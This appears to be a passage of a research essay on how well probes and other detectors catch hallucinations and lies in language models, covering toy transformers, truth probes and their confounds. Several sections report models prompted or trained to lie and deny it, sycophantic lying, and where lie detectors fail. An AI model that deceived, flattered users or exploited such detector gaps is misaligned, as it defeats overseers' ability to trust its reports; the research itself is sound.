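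With more memory, the model would accept fewer invalid tickets, but at 10 bits per ticket it would still accept about 9,800, almost ten times the number of valid tickets.

A stricter threshold can't filter out these errors, because any threshold that accepts the valid tickets also accepts the invalid ones in their group. A probe on the activations has the same limit. It might do better than the model's stated confidence if that confidence doesn't reflect everything the model has stored, but it can't recover information that the weights don't contain unless the probe learned some of the facts during its own training. A careful split of the data is meant to prevent that leak.

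Guo and Li tested the prediction by training two-layer transformers from scratch on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Every training step included all of these strings, labelled as facts, and an equal number of new random strings, labelled as non-facts. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, far too few to store the strings exactly.

In the model with one parameter per string, some non-facts received confidences as high as those of the facts. When the researchers gave errors on facts more weight in the loss, the model recognised the facts more confidently but also gave more non-facts the same confidence. The theorem describes scores that form two perfectly sharp groups, but the measured scores were less sharply divided and spread out considerably when facts had little weight. Still, they carried only about 12 per cent more information about each string than the theoretical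 minimum for the same losses, so the models used their memory almost as efficiently as possible. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Qwen3.5-2B, on random identity numbers and on real book numbers (ISBNs), where the scores carried 14 to 22 per cent more information than the minimum.

These models learned from labelled examples of true and false strings, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict text that leaves out most false claims. The experiment therefore supports the theorem's account of limited memory better than it explains why any particular chatbot hallucinates. The theorem also covers only facts without a pattern, which a model can't infer from other facts.

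### Why catching errors is different from catching lies

Such errors are weak evidence about a model's honesty. If a model has a confidence of 0.89 that an invalid ticket is valid, calling the ticket valid contradicts nothing it has stored. The statement is false, but the model's confidence implies that it is probably true, so a working lie detector should not flag it.

A test made up of hallucinations can't validate a lie detector, whether the score is high or low. Suppose a model has not retained Tobias Renn's birthplace and guesses Lyon. A detector might catch the error because no town clearly stood out when the model tried to recall one. If the model has stored Porto and says Lyon to mislead an inspector, that sign may be missing because recall worked. The conflict between the answer and the stored fact distinguishes the lie. A detector of failed recall could therefore catch nearly every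 hallucination and miss every lie, while a perfect lie detector would flag none of the hallucinations and look useless on the test.

The sampling errors in Hron and colleagues' data are a partial exception. In these cases, the model's most likely answer was correct but the random draw picked another. A detector applied to the finished answer could catch these errors by comparing it with what the model would normally recall, a comparison that a lie detector also needs to make. But the published scores combine sampling errors with real gaps in memory. An experimenter could separate the two by checking the most likely answer to each question, then test whether a detector catches one kind better than the other. Success on the sampling errors would show that the detector can detect when a statement conflicts with a stored fact, but not that it can tell a deliberate falsehood from an accidental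 one.

### What exact labels do improve

Labelling mistakes are especially harmful when the model is rarely wrong. Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's answers are wrong, and that human annotators mislabel 2 per cent of answers, whether right or wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, they correctly mark 49 as wrong but also mark 19 right answers as wrong. Even a perfect detector would then appear to miss 19 of the 68 supposed errors, or 28 per cent. With a controlled corpus, a program assigns the labels by checking each answer against the list of facts, which removes this source of error. The labels are exact only in relation to that list, so if it contains a wrong date, a model that repeats the date counts as correct.

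Experimenters who know exactly what is in the corpus can also find out what a detector responds to by changing one feature of the data at a time. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this by varying how strongly surnames predicted other attributes. They trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. In some versions of the corpus, surnames had no connection with other attributes. In others, each surname was assigned a value, such as a particular birthplace, and people with that surname received that value with a fixed probability of up to 0.9 and a random one otherwise.

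The detectors included a linear probe and several measures of the model's uncertainty. They had to distinguish the models' answers about 2,000 of these people from answers about 2,000 others whose names differed only in the middle name. Some of the detectors worked well when surnames carried no information about birthplace. Their AUROC fell sharply as the link between surname and birthplace grew stronger, because the model could now answer confidently about an unfamiliar person with a familiar surname. The two groups were the same size, so rarer errors can't explain the decline.

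Wang and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that this is a drawback of generalising. A learner that picks up the pattern becomes confident about cases it has never seen, while one that only memorises its examples is easy to check but can answer almost no questions about new cases.

However, this experiment counts every answer about a person with an altered name as a hallucination, although that person doesn't exist and so has no true birthplace. If such people did exist in the same invented world, a guess based on the surname would be right about nine times in ten at the strongest setting. The test therefore measures whether a detector can tell if the model was trained on a particular person, not whether it can tell if an answer is false. A detector may fail because the model has made a reasonable inference, which is less worrying than missing a falsehood.

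In the same study, the researchers also fine-tuned models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown people. With stronger surname links, the models refused fewer of these questions and also answered fewer questions correctly about people from the training data. In the medium-sized models that the researchers examined in detail, nearly all of these lost answers were refusals rather than wrong answers. If the model has stored the answer, "I don't know" is a false statement about its own knowledge. This is more likely a badly learned habit than concealment, but a detector that looks only for wrong birthplaces would miss it.

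### Truth, frequency or exposure?

A truth probe can also pass a test by detecting only whether a statement is familiar to the model. In most test sets, the true statements appeared in the model's training text and the false ones never did.

An experimenter could separate these properties in the invented world of 1,000 people. As in the earlier design, journeys home always end at a person's true birthplace. For some people, the corpus contains twenty sentences about their birthplace, all correct. For others, sixteen of the twenty sentences name the same wrong town and four name the right one. For a third group, the corpus describes their journeys home but never states their birthplace. The experimenter would then test the probe on five kinds of statement.

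| The statement names | True | The most frequent claim | Occurs in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town in all twenty sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The right town, in only four of twenty | Yes | No | Yes |
| The wrong town, in the other sixteen | No | Yes | Yes |
| The right town, shown only by journeys | Yes | No | No |
| A wrong town that no sentence gives as the birthplace | No | No | No |

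The experimenter fits the probe on the first and last kinds, where the three properties can't be told apart, and tests it on the others. A probe that detects truth should accept the second and fourth kinds and reject the third. One that detects frequency should accept only the third, and one that detects exposure should accept the second and third. The corpus should also describe business trips to other towns, and the false statements should name some of those towns. Otherwise a probe could accept the fourth kind just because the person's name and the town had appeared together.

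If the probe gets the fourth kind wrong, the reason may be that the model never connected journeys with birthplaces. The experimenter can check by having the model complete sentences about where these people were born. If it can't name the right towns, its activations may not contain the answer.

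## How far do the small-scale results hold for large pretrained models?

A result from a small model can support four kinds of claim about a large one. The first is that a mechanism is possible. If a one-layer transformer learns to separate true from false sentences by comparing them with its memory, then training on text can produce that mechanism, though it may not do so in a large model. The second is that a trend has the same direction, for instance that models of every size fail to filter out consistent falsehoods. The third, which is more demanding, is that a number also holds for large models, such as the 2 bits of knowledge that small models can store per parameter. The fourth is that a probe or other detector developed on small models is also reliable on large ones.

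The small experiment is enough to show that a mechanism is possible. Testing the other claims, or whether a large model uses the mechanism, requires measurements on large models.

### Looking for the truth mechanism in Llama 3

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* includes two tests on Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta pretrained on ordinary text. Both used CounterFact statements about the languages people speak. In one test, Ravfogel and colleagues put other statements before an unfinished one and measured the model's probability for the correct language. This probability was about 4.55 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones.

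The other test tried to reverse the effect. A linear classifier could separate true from false statements with more than 95 per cent accuracy in the middle and last layers. The researchers calculated the average activations for true statements, μ_T, and for false ones, μ_F, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations h at layer 11:

h′ = h + 3(μ_T − μ_F)

This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false statements.

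We would expect both results from the toy mechanism, but other explanations fit them too. False statements in a prompt also serve as examples, so a prompt that gives two people the wrong languages may lead Llama to name wrong languages too. Large models can learn such reversals from a prompt. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models film reviews labelled with the opposite sentiment, and the larger models often applied the reversed labels to new reviews. A model can do this without having learned that falsehoods cluster in its pretraining text. The steering result also has another possible explanation. True and false statements differ in how familiar they are to the model, so the added vector may contain familiarity as well as truth.

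Neither test checked for the mechanism. To show that Llama uses it, researchers would have to find a subject and its correct attribute cancelling each other in the activations, as they do in the small transformer, and show that preventing the cancellation removes the drop in confidence. Ravfogel and colleagues think real models are unlikely to use the same mechanism and call their toy model a proof of concept.

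Later work makes the steering result harder to interpret. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that some directions in the activations separate true from false only within one subject area, while others do so across many. Steering along the specialised directions made a model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The vector in the Llama 3 test came from a single kind of fact, so the two results are compatible. But they suggest that a large model may make little use of its general truth direction when it answers, even though a probe can detect it.

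### Trends that persist and trends that waver

Krestnikov's small models assigned a coherent false rule about as much probability as the truth, and on his mathematical corpora this remained true for models of up to 3 billion parameters. To test whether it also holds for natural text, he altered the names in 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. In the coherent version, he replaced each name with the same substitute everywhere, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. In the random version, he replaced each name with a random one of the same type. He trained models on equal mixtures of original and altered paragraphs, then measured pair accuracy on 2,000 pairs that were not in the training data.

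Against random substitutions, the models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in about 70 per cent of pairs. Pair accuracy overstates any preference for truth here, as it does with random errors in mathematics, because each particular error is rare. If a paragraph contains one name with 2,800 possible replacements, a model that copies frequencies gives the original a probability of 0.5 and each replacement less than 0.0002, so the original wins practically every comparison. The median paragraph had eight names, which makes any particular altered version rarer still. A model with no preference for truth would therefore score close to 100 per cent, far above the 70 per cent observed.

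The family share can't solve the problem, because nobody can list all the altered versions of a paragraph with eight names. Krestnikov calculated it for paragraphs with a single name. A model with 86 million parameters, trained only on original paragraphs, still gave the correct version just 5.6 per cent of the probability, because it usually couldn't predict which name belonged in an unfamiliar paragraph.

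The coherent substitution allows only one altered version of each paragraph, so the neutral score is 50 per cent. The models scored between 45.9 and 48.7 per cent, so they showed no preference for the truth. But the altered paragraphs were on average 28 characters longer, and only 1 per cent of the pairs had equal lengths, so Krestnikov could not check properly whether length affected the result. The experiment used natural text, but its largest model had only 86 million parameters. A much larger model might notice details that don't fit the substitution, such as people in "Tokyo" who keep eating baguettes. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

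Ravfogel and colleagues' small models memorised facts first and developed a truth signal later, which might suggest that a model that has learned to distinguish truth will keep doing so. Wen and colleagues tested two families of models, OLMo 3 and Apertus, using versions saved at many points in pretraining. They gave each version correctly labelled examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, such as the false claim "The Renaissance began in Japan". Then they asked it about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound will get such questions wrong.

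Models switched repeatedly between judging what was true and judging what sounded true, even after training on trillions of tokens, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A single further training step did not change the behaviour. In a related test, averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of answering compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which one the model uses.

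These results concern answers rather than activations, so a truth signal might persist in the activations while the model's answers follow plausibility. The labelled examples are also ambiguous, because every obvious truth also sounds true, so sorting claims by plausibility fits all the examples. A researcher who tests a large model at only one point in pretraining may also find a behaviour that is absent slightly earlier or later. Similarly, in one of Ravfogel and colleagues' small models trained on English sentences, the accuracy of the truth probe rose early, fell and then rose again.

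There is better evidence that adopting a speaker's views can change a model's statements while changing little inside the model. In the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the small model apparently computed both the true and the false result, then selected one according to the agent's name. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied the same question in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, where Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures and typical people of past eras. One of the claims for Charles Darwin was that light waves travel through an invisible medium called the aether, which people of his time believed and physicists now reject.

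The researchers scaled a truth probe so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After they trained the model on 300 answers in each character's voice, it nearly always identified itself as the character, but the probe's score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. The model defended these beliefs 14 per cent of the time when challenged. A more thorough method of character training raised the score by 0.12 and the rate of defence to 62 per cent.

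Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. After this training, the probe's score for false claims about historical evils rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56 per cent of the time. The statements differed from those in the role-play tests, so the comparison is imperfect. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may track something like plausibility instead of belief, but the larger shifts at least show that its scores can move. Role-play in this large model therefore resembles the small model's choice between two results, while heavier training can change what the model treats as true.

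### Why the numbers rarely carry over

*It's All Training* (2026), a study of models trained on synthetic text, compares the figure of 2 bits per parameter from models trained on invented biographies with an estimate of about 3.6 bits from transformers that memorised random strings. Outsiders can't use either figure to work out how many facts a commercial model has stored, because they don't know how often each fact appeared in its training text or how much junk surrounded it. The preference for truth that Krestnikov measured may also be larger or smaller with other corpora and network designs.

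A detector may not reach its published score even when researchers repeat the same experiment. *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated earlier work in which a probe had reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. The researchers found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73 per cent of deceptive answers.

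### What happens to truth probes

A researcher can't apply a small model's probe to a large model, because the probe's weights fit the activations of one particular network. The method for building the probe can carry over, including which statements to train on and which layer and tokens to read. Recent work on large models shows that the choice of statements matters a great deal.

Ying and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This is encouraging for the small-scale work, which left unclear whether a signal learned from one relation would extend to another.

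On what the researchers call sycophantic lying, the probes did hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect examples, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a description of the user as an expert who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. But someone who defers to a person with a doctorate in mathematics may have sincerely changed their mind. If the model did too, it believed its new answer, and a probe for lies should not have flagged it. The low AUROC may therefore be partly due to mislabeled examples.

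When the researchers trained a probe on all the kinds of data together, it did well on each kind. The model's activations therefore contain a direction that works for every kind, but training a probe on plain facts alone does not find it. An experimenter who develops a method on simple invented facts could easily miss such a direction too.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many probes also respond to something that only correlates with truth in their training data. They had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters answer questions as characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer in its usual role as an assistant. This definition is debatable, since a model playing a character may not be asserting anything, but the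 researchers chose it because users can be misled either way.

At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. False answers, and only false answers, therefore came after an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers after the same instruction to play the character. In a further test, they set a sum, asked for the answer to be written in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that tracks obedience will label the wrong answer as the honest one.

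The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Chance is 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe labeled correct answers as incorrect and incorrect ones as correct.

| What the probe learned from | Answers after their own prompts | Both answers after the character's prompt | Correct answer disobeys, wrong one obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
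| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe. Its training data include true answers that disobey an instruction, which prevents the probe from confusing obedience with truth. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because it was not trained on them. The researchers expect other confusions to remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all their tests for particular confusions but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

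The remedy is the same as in the invented world, which is to test the model on statements whose truth doesn't match their frequency or the model's exposure to them. This way of building a test carries over to large pretrained models better than any particular probe.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

*Did you lie?* tested four lie detectors on 31 models with publicly available weights, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. The researchers asked each model only general-knowledge questions that it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, adding instructions that led it either to answer honestly or to lie. One detector was another language model that read the tested model's written reasoning and answer. Two were probes, one of which read the tested model's activations as it answered the question "Did you lie?". The fourth asked the model fifty unrelated yes-or-no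 questions after its answer and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of its replies.

All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between a detector's accuracy and a general index of capability. But these models lied because a prompt led them to. More capable models may follow such prompts more reliably and represent them more clearly, in which case a detector could improve by recognising the instruction. The results of von Klinski and colleagues make this a serious possibility.

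The researchers then trained two related 27-billion-parameter models, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, to behave in certain ways and to deny it. Some versions assumed that the user was a woman, used this assumption when it mattered, and claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers checked whether the assumption carried over to new tasks, such as a translation into French where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. Overall, the versions of Qwen 3.6 that assumed a man or a woman showed the intended assumption in 78 per cent of cases. These tests rely on how a model uses a belief, as the journeys home did in the world of 1,000 people.

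The next table compares the median results of the three detectors that don't read the written reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag, so random guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, lies on instruction | AUROC, trained lies |
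|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Fifty unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer fell almost to chance in balanced accuracy but kept an AUROC of 0.75. It still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, no longer separated the two well.

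Training was not the only reason for the decline. The probe on the answer and the detector based on unrelated questions already did poorly when the researchers used a prompt to produce the same denials about gender. These two detectors seem unable to detect this kind of lie, whatever causes it. The probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted denials, so training is the more likely cause of its decline.

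The detector that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the model's belief. This kind of bias is hard to avoid. To label a statement as a lie, researchers need evidence that the model believes otherwise, so their collection contains only lies that some method can already detect. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other checks.

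### Can errors become harder to detect while lies become easier?

Hron and colleagues concluded from their knowledge-graph models that larger models' errors are harder to detect. This seems to contradict the improvement in *Did you lie?*, but Hron and colleagues studied hallucinations, while *Did you lie?* studied lies told on instruction. As a model learns more, it stops making the easy mistakes, and the hallucinations that remain may be the difficult cases. Instructed lies don't change in this way, because researchers can make a model lie about anything it knows.

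The measures also differ, since Hron and colleagues' AUC-PR falls when errors become rarer, while balanced accuracy doesn't fall just for that reason. A detector could therefore catch most of the lies a large model tells on instruction but miss most of its rare hallucinations. The researchers tested lies that models were trained to tell only on the two Qwen models, so it's still unclear how detection of those lies changes with model size.

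### What the small corpora leave out

The four-token corpus contains only one relation and no logical links between facts. In ordinary text, facts constrain each other. If Porto is in Portugal, someone born in Porto was born in Portugal, and a person can't be both alive and dead. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that such constraints narrow the range of plausible falsehoods. These constraints might help a large model detect a false statement even when it has never stored the relevant fact.

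Most small models also lack the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and this training may change how a model represents truth. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained-only versions. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 before assistant training, but afterwards with only 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Findings about a model trained only to predict text may be a poor guide to the assistant built from it.

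Most of the small models have no goals that a false statement could advance and no representation of a listener. Sycophancy depends on what a user believes and what the model's training rewarded, so training on a corpus of biographies can't reproduce it. The game with the inspector would add a listener and a reward, but only for one narrow kind of statement.

### The case for keeping the models simple

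These omissions also make a causal conclusion possible. Ravfogel and colleagues could raise the share of true sequences from 99.9 to 100 per cent, without changing anything else, and see the truth signal disappear from the fully trained model. Nobody can do this with Llama 3. Retraining it would be very expensive, and removing every falsehood from its training text would also remove many subjects, authors and styles. If the truth signal then disappeared, any of these changes might be responsible.

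A causal result from a small model still applies only to that kind of model. A simplification can also create the effect that a researcher wants to explain, as fixed attention did when every sequence was true. The sensible response is to add complications one at a time, as Ravfogel and colleagues did when they moved from fixed to trained attention and then to English sentences. An effect that survives several such steps is more likely to survive the next, but it may still disappear in a model that differs in many ways at once.

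### SYNTH, a corpus between the two

*It's All Training* describes SYNTH, a corpus built by the French company PleIAs that lies between invented biographies and web text. SYNTH contains almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Other language models wrote questions, reasoning and answers from passages in these articles, and PleIAs trained new models from scratch on the result. The new models have between 56 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest uses only about 1 billion for any one token. They can follow instructions without a separate stage of assistant training because the corpus already contains questions and answers.

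Researchers can list SYNTH's source articles but not its individual facts, at least not the way Allen-Zhu and Li can list a birthplace for every person. They would have to extract every claim from about 80 million tokens of source text, then check that a thousand times as much generated text added no new claims. The models that generated the text had learned from other data and could have introduced other facts or errors. SYNTH also includes arithmetic, creative writing and questions with absurd premises.

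The study's test of accuracy shows the difficulty. The researchers asked their models what they knew about 500 subjects from the corpus, split the answers into separate claims, and had another language model compare these with the Wikipedia articles. For the largest model, the articles supported 46 per cent of the claims, contradicted 10 per cent and did not settle the other 44 per cent.

Knowing the source articles is still useful. The researchers also asked about 600 subjects whose Wikipedia articles were not among the sources. The largest model declined to answer for 67 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent of subjects in the corpus. When it did answer, 62 per cent of the claims that the articles could confirm or refute were correct, compared with 82 per cent for subjects in the corpus. A web-trained model with about the same number of active parameters declined for only 7 per cent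 of the missing subjects, and 81 per cent of its checkable claims were correct, presumably because its training data covered many of these subjects. The SYNTH model may also have learned something about them, since an article on one subject usually mentions others. A missing article is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than a birthplace the experimenter deliberately withheld.

SYNTH also allows controlled changes at a larger scale. The researchers retrained a model of about 600 million parameters on the same questions and answers without the written reasoning. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 9.1 percentage points. Its recall of facts fell by only 0.5 points, so the drop on TruthfulQA has more to do with how the model uses its knowledge than with how much it has. However, TruthfulQA measures accuracy rather than honesty, and neither version had an incentive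 to lie.

The corpus teaches models to mark claims in their reasoning as certain or uncertain. In the largest model, the average share of supported claims was 50 per cent when marks of certainty outnumbered marks of uncertainty, and 41 per cent when they were outnumbered. In the smallest model, which has 56 million parameters, the share was 17 per cent in both cases, though the model made slightly fewer claims when it marked itself as uncertain. Someone who tested only a model of that size would have concluded that the marks were unrelated to accuracy.

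A study of lying could apply the same method to an invented encyclopedia that a program generates from a database. The experimenter would then have an exact list of the intended facts, along with varied prose, many relations and logical links between them. If another language model wrote the prose, the experimenter would still have to look for added claims, but could check them against the database instead of a Wikipedia article that may not mention them.
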